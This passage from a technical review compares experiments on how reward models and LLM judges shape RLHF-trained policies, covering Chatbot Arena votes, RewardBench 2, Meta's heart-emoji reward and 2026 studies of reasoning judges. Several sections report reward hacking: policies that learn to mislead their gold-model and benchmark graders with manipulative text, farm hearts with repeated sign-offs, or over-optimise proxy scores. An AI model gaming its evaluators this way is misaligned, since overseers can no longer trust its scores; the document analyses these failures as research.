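The top four policies clearly beat the bottom four, whose scores are about the same as the starting policy's. The differences are modest, however. The first-ranked policy leads the last by 44 points, which means winning 56 per cent of comparisons. The largest reward model produced the lowest-ranked policy. This doesn't contradict the gold-model results on size, because these reward models also differ in training data and design.

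Differences in answer length and formatting explain little of the ranking. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the scores for both, the order hardly changed and the gap between first and last shrank only from 44 points to 39. The intervals in the table cover uncertainty from the votes but not from training. There was only one policy per reward model, so it is unknown how much a second training run would have changed the scores.

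### Which tests predicted the votes

The tests come from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark that Frick and colleagues built. Its human-preference part has 16,038 Arena comparisons between the 20 chatbots. Its correctness part has 2,555 prompts with checkable answers and 32 responses to each prompt.

Accuracy on the human-preference part predicted the Arena scores best, and Frick and colleagues report a headline correlation of 0.77. The overall accuracies in the table give a correlation of 0.71. Average correctness accuracy gives 0.60, although accuracy on maths alone gives 0.75. The chatbot ranking's correlation with the Arena scores was close to zero.

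Of the nine reward models, Skywork-Gemma-27B ranked the 20 chatbots best but was the least accurate on individual pairs. A reward model's mistakes can cancel out when it compares two chatbots over hundreds of responses, but DPO trains on individual pairs, so each mistake becomes a wrong label.

These correlations are very uncertain. With nine policies, the 95 per cent confidence interval for 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared dozens of combinations of measure and prompt category, and the best of dozens will look good partly by luck. Leaving out the two Athene models lowers the correlation for overall accuracy from 0.71 to 0.28. (Four of the paper's authors had also helped to build Athene, but the voters didn't know which model they were judging.)

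The human-preference test also had an advantage over the other tests, because its pairs, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena. It may therefore predict Arena users' preferences better than other people's.

The older RewardBench did worse, correlating negatively with the Arena scores. It has 2,985 prompts with one preferred and one rejected response each, in four categories: ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Some pairs contrast working code with buggy code, or an appropriate refusal with an unsafe answer. Frick and colleagues argue that artificially constructed pairs differ from what a reward model is given in training. But they had selected the nine models partly for their high RewardBench scores, which left little variation for the benchmark to explain.

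### Does the weakest category matter most?

Frick and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's worst category predicts the votes better than its average does. They measured its accuracy in six categories: hard prompts, easy prompts, instruction following, coding, maths and pairs of similar responses. They then put the results on a common scale and combined them in different ways, ranging from taking each reward model's lowest result to taking its highest. Giving more weight to the low results raised the correlation with the Arena scores for nearly every measure, and for accuracy the correlation reached 0.80.

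Nemotron-340B fits this pattern. Among the nine reward models, it tied for third on instruction following and ranked fourth on maths, but it was second to last on coding and on similar responses, and its policy finished last. OffsetBias-8B is an exception, since it ranked seventh or eighth in all six categories but its policy finished fourth.

An increase from 0.71 to 0.80 means little with nine policies. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any category during training. That is a danger in long reinforcement learning runs but a less convincing explanation here, because the policies were trained on a fixed set of pairs and couldn't generate new responses for the reward model to score. A simpler explanation is that a reward model weak at coding produces bad coding labels for the policy to learn from.

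### What the votes say about gold-model experiments

ArmoRM, one of the nine reward models, was also the gold model in the experiments by Hong, Razin, Shang and their colleagues. It agreed with Arena users on only 60.6 per cent of pairs, while a baseline that favours longer responses agreed on 59.8 per cent.

ArmoRM does more than measure length. When people preferred the shorter response, it agreed with them 57 per cent of the time, while the baseline agreed only 6 per cent of the time. People disagree with each other, so no model could approach 100 per cent, and the best combination of LLM judges reached 68.6 per cent. Even so, a policy could match ArmoRM's preferences closely but those of Arena users only loosely. Frick and colleagues don't report scores from ArmoRM or another gold model for their nine policies. Such scores would show directly whether the gold model ranks the policies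 as people do.

The experiment also provides little evidence about over-optimisation, because each reward model chose among only 16 responses from the starting policy and one pass through the pairs takes just 125 updates. Problems can start much later in long runs. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a PPO run at ByteDance whose test scores peaked at around 3,500 steps and then declined. Frick and colleagues caution that PPO may need different qualities in a reward model than DPO. In the OpenAI experiments, the advantage of larger reward models became clear only late in reinforcement learning, so the nine reward models might well rank differently after a long run.

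### RewardBench 2 and benchmark results

Saumya Malik and colleagues compared many more reward models in *RewardBench 2*, but they evaluated the trained policies with benchmarks rather than gold scores or human votes. Most of these benchmarks test knowledge, maths, coding or instruction following, so they can miss improvements that people would notice, because a policy can become more pleasant to use without getting better at maths.

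The test has 1,865 prompts in six areas. In most areas, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. About 70 per cent of the prompts are previously unpublished queries from real users, so reward models are unlikely to have trained on them.

The test predicted the results of best-of-16 sampling well. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that had not yet had preference training. The correlation between test score and average benchmark result was 0.87. They also tried generating responses with stronger models, but these gave so many correct answers that the choice of reward model made less difference. The correlation may therefore be lower for the models that developers use.

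The results with PPO were very different. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting policy against 17 of the reward models, with a KL coefficient of 0.05. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on the PPO benchmarks. The two result columns below should not be compared with each other because they use different sets of benchmarks.

| Reward models | Number | Test score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
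|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from Tulu, familiar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same, but trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built from Tulu, other prompts only | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The mismatch between reward model and policy was most damaging for the three reward models built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Policies trained on them with PPO hardly improved, even though the reward models had high test scores. Tulu and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were fine-tuned from the same base model, so even a fairly small difference in origin seems to have mattered. Among the nine reward models that matched the policy and its prompts, test scores spanned almost 19 points, but the outcomes were practically the same.

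Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between test score and PPO result is 0.72, but it falls to −0.72 without the three models trained on reversed labels. The test can therefore identify a very bad reward model, but among the other 14, higher scores tended to go with worse policies. For the same 14 models, the correlation is also negative with the original RewardBench (−0.81) and the human-preference part of PPE (−0.29).

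Malik and colleagues recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own policy, instead of using the reward model itself. They also found that reward models slightly favour responses from the model they were built from, but this doesn't explain why policies trained with mismatched reward models did so poorly. Differences in reward scale might contribute. Lowering the KL coefficient to 0.0325 did not close the gap, but reward scales can differ by much more than this change in the coefficient.

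The same rule doesn't hold for the human votes. Skywork-Llama-8B was built from the same Llama model as the policy in the Arena experiment, yet training against it brought no gain. InternLM2-7B, which came from a different family, produced the third-best policy. The two experiments used different training algorithms and measures of success, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

### Later studies with human judges

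No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the Arena experiment with a new set of reward models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares policies trained against different reward models, but on automatic benchmarks. Its human evaluation covers only the reward models, the best of which agreed with people on 81.2 per cent of pairs. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), people compared a trained policy with its starting policy. They preferred the trained policy in 50.7 per cent of comparisons and the starting policy in 8.7 per cent. This small check covered only one trained policy, so it can't show which reward model works best.

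The closest later experiment comes from Meta. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the company's chatbot would respond to a message with a heart emoji. They then trained three 70-billion-parameter policies that differed only in how much weight this reward model had beside two others, for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, each policy answered at least a million prompts:

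| Weight on heart prediction | Change in rate of hearts |
|---|---|
| 0 | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | +28% |

Users leave a heart on only about 0.1 per cent of messages, so a million answers would get about 1,000 hearts. With that many, the 28 per cent increase is far larger than chance would explain, while the 9.7 per cent increase is only just distinguishable from chance. Before anyone trained a policy against the reward model, its average score already had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot.

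The rate of hearts kept rising as optimisation became stronger, unlike the gold score in an over-optimised run, but the policies' helpfulness and safety scores fell. The policy with the largest weight learned to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because users often leave a heart at the end of a friendly conversation.

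## Judges that reason before scoring: two experiments of 2026 with opposite results

Many developers now replace the scoring reward model with a judge, a language model that writes its verdict as text. Some judges give only the verdict, and others write their reasoning first. Reasoning usually makes the verdicts more accurate, so training with reasoning judges might also produce better policies.

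Two gold-model experiments in 2026 tested whether judges that reason before scoring produce better policies, and they reached opposite conclusions. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that policies trained against reasoning judges reached much higher gold scores than those trained against answer-only judges, although their experiment also shows that a high gold score can mean little. Raychev and colleagues found that answer-only judges produced the better policies in seven of eight comparisons. The two teams trained their reasoning judges differently, which probably explains part of the conflict.

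### From a number to a written verdict

A judge keeps the language model's ordinary output layer and writes words, unlike a Bradley-Terry reward model. The simplest kind needs no training. As Lambert describes it, developers give an existing language model a prompt, two responses, and much the same instructions a human annotator would get, then ask which response is better.

Developers can also train a judge on preference pairs. *GRAM* (2025) compares the judge's loss with the Bradley-Terry loss. Both are −ln P, but for a judge, P is the probability that the model outputs the preferred response's label, "A" or "B", given the prompt and both responses.

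A judge that reads both responses together can compare them detail by detail. But if it doesn't score each response separately, its preferences can be circular, and its verdict can change when the responses swap places.

Other judges read one response at a time and write a grade. Most of the judges in the experiment by Liu and colleagues gave whole numbers from 0 to 9. Several responses to the same prompt would often get the same grade, which would leave the policy little to learn from. The researchers therefore used the average of the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. If a judge gives 7 a probability of 70 per cent and 8 a probability of 30 per cent, the reward is 7.3.

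A reasoning judge writes an analysis first, then gives a verdict that depends on it. This takes far more computing. The most thorough reasoning judge that Liu and colleagues trained wrote nearly 1,000 tokens per grade on average, and the researchers set aside as many processors for their reasoning judges as for the policy. Training a reasoning judge also seems to require a suitable starting model. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that an attempt to train one from an ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama model failed, and that the researchers then switched to a model that already reasoned before answering.

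There was a good argument for using judges that reason before scoring, despite their drawbacks. *Think-RM* (2025) cites earlier findings that such judges hold up better than Bradley-Terry models on unfamiliar responses, which policy training produces. But the 2026 experiments compare one kind of judge with another, and neither trained a Bradley-Terry model for comparison.

### Reasoning judges and high gold scores

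Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI with about 120 billion parameters, as the gold model, partly because they could read its reasoning. The judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The gold model graded responses from a public preference dataset, producing about 164,000 training examples. Models other than the policies wrote all of these responses.

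The answer-only judges learned to write the gold model's grade directly. The reasoning judges, which went up to 8 billion parameters, learned in two stages:

1. In distillation, the judge learned to reproduce both the gold model's written reasoning and its grade.
2. In a GRPO stage, the judge wrote its own reasoning and earned 1 − (its grade − gold grade)²/81, or −1 if it gave no valid grade.

The second formula is lenient towards small mistakes, since a judge that is two points off still earns 0.95. This stage helped mostly with formatting. After distillation alone, 5 to 10 per cent of the judges' outputs were unusable, for example because they never stopped. GRPO reduced this to below 1 per cent.

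The researchers then trained three policies with each judge, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They used GRPO without a KL penalty and trained for up to 1,200 steps. During training, the gold model graded each policy's responses to 1,000 held-out prompts.

Every policy trained with an answer-only judge over-optimised. Most eventually earned the highest possible grade from their judge while the gold score rose and then fell. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, as larger reward models had done at OpenAI in 2022, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it. KL penalties with coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1 didn't either.

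With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. With 1.7-billion-parameter judges, the gold score eventually fell even when the judge reasoned, though it peaked higher and declined less than when the judge answered directly.

### What copying the gold model's reasoning adds

The obvious explanation would be that the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often. Liu and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, where disagreement is the squared difference between grades. They scaled alpha so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. An alpha of 88 therefore means that the average squared difference is 12 per cent of what randomly matched grades would give.

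| Judge | Agreement | Gold scores of its policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, answer-only | 87.82 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, answer-only, with grading criteria | 89.72 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.94 | Reached high levels |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.34 | Reached high levels |
| 4B, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.10 | Over-optimised |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.99 | Over-optimised |
| 8B, short reasoning | 79.88 | Over-optimised more severely |
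| 8B, medium reasoning | 85.99 | Between short and full reasoning |

Agreement with the gold model doesn't explain the results. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold model less than the 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge did, yet policies trained with the reasoning judge reached far higher gold scores. Three judges in the table have nearly identical agreement scores (85.94, 85.99 and 85.99), but each led to a different outcome. This comparison is better controlled than the earlier ones, because all three judges started from models in the same family and learned from the same gold model.

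The GRPO-only judges are the most informative comparison. They reasoned before grading, but they never saw the gold model's reasoning and learned only from whether their grades were close to the gold model's. Policies trained against them over-optimised in much the same way as those trained against answer-only judges. Reasoning before grading was therefore not enough to produce the high gold scores, and Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold model's reasoning is essential. They didn't try distilling the reasoning of another capable model, so it remains unclear whether the reasoning has to come from the gold model.

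Giving a judge grading criteria did not substitute for reasoning. The gold model wrote a list of specific criteria for each prompt, and a 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge used these lists both in training and when grading the policy. The lists raised its agreement to 89.72, the highest in the table, but the policies trained against it still over-optimised.

Policies also did better when their judges reasoned longer. The three 8-billion-parameter judges, with short, medium and full reasoning, wrote 43, 200 and 982 tokens on average. Their agreement with the gold model rose in the same order, so this comparison can't separate the effect of longer reasoning from the effect of better grades. The judge with short reasoning also learned from fewer examples, about 125,000 compared with 164,000 or 165,000 for the others.

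An untrained Qwen3-4B model served as a reasoning judge. The grades it gave rose quickly during policy training, but the gold score improved only a little.

### When the policy misleads the gold model

Liu and colleagues read the high-scoring responses and found that the policies had learned to mislead the gold model rather than serve the user better.

A high gold score therefore doesn't guarantee good responses. The policies matched the gold model's preferences very well by the usual measure of success in these experiments. The gold score never fell, which would have been the usual warning sign, so the problem could be found only by reading the responses.

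gpt-oss-120b had instructions to give very low grades to text written to manipulate the grade, so the high grades were mistakes even by the experiment's own criteria. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times to target the problem, without success. If a gold model only outputs a number, one can argue that its preferences are right by definition, since the experiment uses them as the standard. That argument is weaker for a model with written instructions.

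GPT-4.1 showed the same weakness when Liu and colleagues used it as the judge for Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark on which a language model compares responses with those of a reference model. The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.6 per cent on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2. It scored only 39.1 per cent on the benchmark's harder prompts, and the policies that started from the two Qwen models did less well overall. But GPT-4.1 had played no part in the training, so a policy that has misled one automatic evaluator can also mislead a second.

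Distillation may have passed the gold model's weaknesses on to the judges, so that a policy that learned to mislead its judge would also mislead the gold model. This is an inference, but it fits the results for the GRPO-only judges, whose policies also earned very high rewards from the judges but did not score similarly well with the gold model. The 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge could also fit, if it was too small to copy the gold model closely enough for the same text to mislead both.

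Using several gold models offers some protection. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026) averaged the results of three from different companies (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5). They trained Qwen3 policies with GRPO on medical, legal and financial questions, using judges that checked each response against a list of criteria. More agreement with the gold models did not always mean a better policy here either. On difficult medical questions, the judges Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with the gold models about equally well (an F1 score of 0.76, where 1 is perfect). The 8-billion-parameter policy trained with Gemma as judge reached 0.34, one of the strongest results, while the policy trained with Qwen3 8B as judge ended below its starting level.

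Averaging can't correct a weakness that all the gold models share, as Plesner and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment by Liu and colleagues doesn't show how common such weaknesses are, because gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI. Tests with other companies' models and with people would show whether the same responses mislead them too.

gpt-oss-120b is an imperfect substitute for human judges. Lai and colleagues found that it agreed with human preferences on 76.5 per cent of pairs in one dataset and 64.5 per cent in a dataset of Chatbot Arena votes. The responses in their test did not come from a policy optimised against gpt-oss-120b, so it probably agreed with people much less often on the responses in this experiment.

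### Answer-only judges ahead in seven of eight settings

Raychev and colleagues studied creative writing using LitBench, a dataset of pairs of stories that Reddit users wrote for the same prompt. The story with more votes counts as the better one. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 of these pairs and used it as the gold model. It agreed with the vote-based labels on 79 per cent of held-out pairs. They had it output only a verdict, without reasoning, to keep the cost down.

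The gold model then labelled more pairs of human-written stories, and Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters trained on these labels. Answer-only judges learned to give the verdict directly, while reasoning judges learned with GRPO, which rewarded any reasoning that ended in the right verdict. At every size, the reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories.

The policies were also Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and were trained with online DPO. At each step the policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts. The judge compared each pair in both orders, and the pair was dropped from training if the verdicts cancelled out. The researchers saved sample stories every ten steps, had the gold model compare them, and turned the results into Elo ratings.

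With a policy and judges of 4 billion parameters, the answer-only judge led to a peak rating of 961 and the reasoning judge to a peak of 803. The second policy reached its peak at step 320 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. Over the same period its rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, which is over-optimisation in its usual form. (The two evaluators' ratings have separate scales, so only the directions are comparable.)

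The final figure is noisy. Ten steps earlier, the same policy had a rating of 577. A policy trained with an untrained reasoning judge rose from 414 to 542 in those ten steps, which briefly put it ahead. But a fall of 300 points is much larger than these changes, so the decline looks real.

A separate set of ratings covers all the policies together. It includes eight settings in which an answer-only judge and a reasoning judge of the same size trained the same policy:

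| Policy | Judges | Lead of the answer-only judge at peak | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead is 126 points, which corresponds to winning 67 per cent of comparisons. Five of the eight intervals exclude zero. The intervals cover only the uncertainty from the comparisons between stories. There was only one policy for each judge and setting, so a second training run could change any row. Four of the rows also use the same two 4-billion-parameter judges, so one unusually good or bad judge would affect half the table.

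Policies trained with reasoning judges lost more of their gains, falling by an average of 130 points from peak to final rating, compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only judges. Larger policies also peaked sooner with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy at step 130. Gao and colleagues had found no sign that larger policies over-optimise earlier, but they compared policies at equal KL divergence, and a larger policy may simply move away from its starting point in fewer steps.

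### Judge size and half-trained judges

Both kinds of judge improved with size, but the answer-only judges did so more consistently. With answer-only judges of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the 4-billion-parameter policy reached peak ratings of 1,488, 1,549 and 1,719. These come from the same set of ratings as the table above, so they aren't comparable with 961 and 803. With reasoning judges, the policy's peak was slightly higher for the 8-billion-parameter judge (1,507) than for the 14-billion-parameter one (1,451).

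Raychev and colleagues fitted a formula to all 16 policies. In this fit, doubling the judge's size is associated with an increase of 136 points for answer-only judges and 116 for reasoning judges, measured over each policy's five best snapshots. The formula has six coefficients for 16 data points, so these numbers only summarise these runs.

A further test used reasoning judges from different stages of their training. Over 300 steps of GRPO, a 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on fixed pairs rose from 59.7 to 82.3 per cent. The version from step 250 was 79.2 per cent accurate but trained a better policy than the final version. Perhaps the last 50 steps mainly taught the judge to recognise features of human-written stories that mean something different in the policy's stories. The researchers offer the related hypothesis that GRPO rewards reasoning that leads to the right verdict on the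 training pairs but may not stay reliable elsewhere. They did not test either idea, and because each judge trained only one policy, the difference could also be due to chance.

### A second judge and some repetitive stories

To see whether the advantage depended on their gold model, Raychev and colleagues had a different model, an untuned Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, compare some of the stories. They took 40 prompts from each of two settings, both with the 4-billion-parameter policy. For each prompt, the Qwen3 model chose between a story from the answer-only judge's policy and one from the reasoning judge's policy, each policy at its peak.

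| Judges | Wins for the answer-only judge's policy | 95% interval | Share implied by the gold ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 17 of 40 | 28.5–57.8% | 69% |
| 14B | 25 of 40 | 47.0–75.8% | 82% |
| Both | 42 of 80 | 41.7–63.1% | 75% |

The researchers call the check inconclusive, and it is inconclusive about which kind of judge is better. It says more about the size of the advantage. The last column converts the leads of 135 and 269 points into expected win rates, and all three lie above the intervals for the second judge. If the second judge had shared the gold model's preferences, it should have picked the answer-only judge's policy about 60 times out of 80. The large leads in the gold ratings therefore seem to depend partly on this particular gold model. (The second judge also had different instructions and saw each pair in only one order, which could account for some of the difference.)

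High ratings did not rule out obvious flaws in this experiment either. When the policy and judges all had 4 billion parameters, 94 per cent of the stories that the answer-only judge's policy wrote at its peak began with the same line. The gold model compared individual stories, so it could not detect this repetition, which a reader who asked for several stories would quickly notice.

### Why the results might differ

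The two experiments differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gold model | gpt-oss-120b, with reasoning | Qwen3-32B trained on story votes, verdict only |
| Training of reasoning judges | Copying the gold model's reasoning, then GRPO | GRPO only |
| Form of the verdict | Mostly a grade for one response | A choice between two |
| Task | General instructions | Short stories |
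| Policy training | GRPO, up to 1,200 steps | Online DPO, about 460 steps |

The training of the reasoning judges is the most promising explanation for the conflicting results because Liu and colleagues tested it directly. When they left out distillation, as Raychev and colleagues did, their reasoning judges lost their advantage. This explains why reasoning judges trained with GRPO alone shouldn't be expected to beat answer-only judges, but not why they did worse in Raychev and colleagues' experiment. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the GRPO-only judges led to over-optimisation similar to that of answer-only judges, with no clear sign that it was more severe.

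Raychev and colleagues tried distillation with a 4-billion-parameter judge, using reasoning written by Qwen3-32B. Accuracy reached only 64.7 per cent, compared with 83.2 per cent for GRPO. But this was not the same method, because their gold model produced no reasoning for a judge to copy. Qwen3-32B's reasoning presumably reflected its own story preferences more than the Reddit votes that the gold model was trained on.

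*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also supports the idea that rewarding only the verdict produces poor reasoning. It compared judges' reasons with those human experts wrote for the same pairs of responses. The untrained judge recovered 25 per cent of the human reasons. GRPO on verdicts alone lowered this to 21 per cent, while also rewarding reasons that matched the experts' raised it to 37 per cent. After verdict-only training, 62 per cent of the judge's reasons praised one response without comparing it with the other, up from 18 per cent. The policy trained with the better-reasoning judge scored 69.1 per cent on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard v2, compared with 62.0 per cent for the policy trained with the verdict-only judge. These scores are weak evidence of better writing, because a policy can reach nearly 90 per cent on that benchmark by misleading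 its evaluator.

Lai and colleagues provide a stronger test because some of their benchmarks have answers that a program can check. They trained Qwen3-8B policies with two kinds of reasoning judge. One kind earned its reward for correct verdicts alone, and the other only when its reasons also matched a reference. Splitting their eight benchmarks into two groups gives these averages:

| | Five benchmarks with checkable answers | Three benchmarks graded by a language model |
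|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 57.8 | 47.4 |
| 8B judge, verdicts only | 53.7 | 64.1 |
| 8B judge, verdicts and reasons | 55.4 | 66.8 |
| 14B judge, verdicts only | 55.8 | 65.2 |
| 14B judge, verdicts and reasons | 57.0 | 69.5 |

Checking the reasons helped in both columns and with both sizes of judge, so its benefit isn't limited to higher grades from another language model. All four policies nevertheless got worse at the tasks with checkable answers, while their grades from language models rose steeply. Neither of these studies included an answer-only judge, so they support the explanation only indirectly.

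The form of the verdict alone can't explain the conflict. Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment with 8-billion-parameter judges that chose between two responses, and rewarded each response according to the share of the other seven in its group that it beat. After training, the reasoning judge agreed with the gold model on 94.8 per cent of pairs and the answer-only judge on 90.0 per cent. The answer-only judge's policy over-optimised again, and the reasoning judge's policy again reached a high gold score by similar means. The training algorithm was still GRPO, so the test doesn't rule out an effect of online DPO.

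The task might matter, since different tasks call for different kinds of reasoning. *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges do worse when their way of reasoning doesn't suit the task. A judge can check step by step whether a response follows an instruction, but step-by-step reasoning may be less useful for deciding which of two stories is more enjoyable. However, reasoning made Raychev and colleagues' judges more accurate on human-written stories. If the task explains why reasoning did harm, the harm must appear only once the policy's stories differ from the human-written ones.

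Training length could also contribute. In the first experiment, gold scores began to rise steeply only after 700 to 1,000 steps, and the second experiment's main ratings stop at about 460. The steps are not equivalent, because the algorithms and batch sizes differ. Still, much of the reasoning judges' advantage in the first experiment came from a late discovery that a shorter run might have missed.

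Distillation explains only half of the conflict. The other half may come from how closely the judges resembled the gold model. In both experiments, the more successful judges reached their verdicts in the same way as the gold model. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the gold model reasoned before scoring, and the judges trained to copy its reasoning did better. In Raychev and colleagues' experiment, the gold model and the more successful judges were all Qwen3 models trained directly on verdicts to answer without reasoning. Judges that resemble the gold model may share more of its mistakes on unfamiliar responses, as Eisenstein and colleagues found for reward models from the same pretraining run. A policy that exploits those shared mistakes would then lose less of its gold score.

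Neither team tested this explanation, though Raychev and colleagues raise a version of it. They suggest that fine-tuned judges may revert to their original models' preferences when the stories become unfamiliar, and that answer-only judges and an answer-only gold model would then revert to similar preferences. Their second judge, also an answer-only Qwen3 model, showed no clear preference for the answer-only judges' policies, which is a small reason to doubt this. Any shared bias may come more from the training on story votes than from the Qwen3 family.

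A direct test would use two gold models, one that reasons and one that doesn't, to label the same pairs, then train both kinds of judge on each set of labels. If resemblance matters, the better judge should be the kind that matches the gold model. People would also have to read the resulting responses, because a policy can mislead both gold models, so their scores wouldn't be enough to tell which responses are better.
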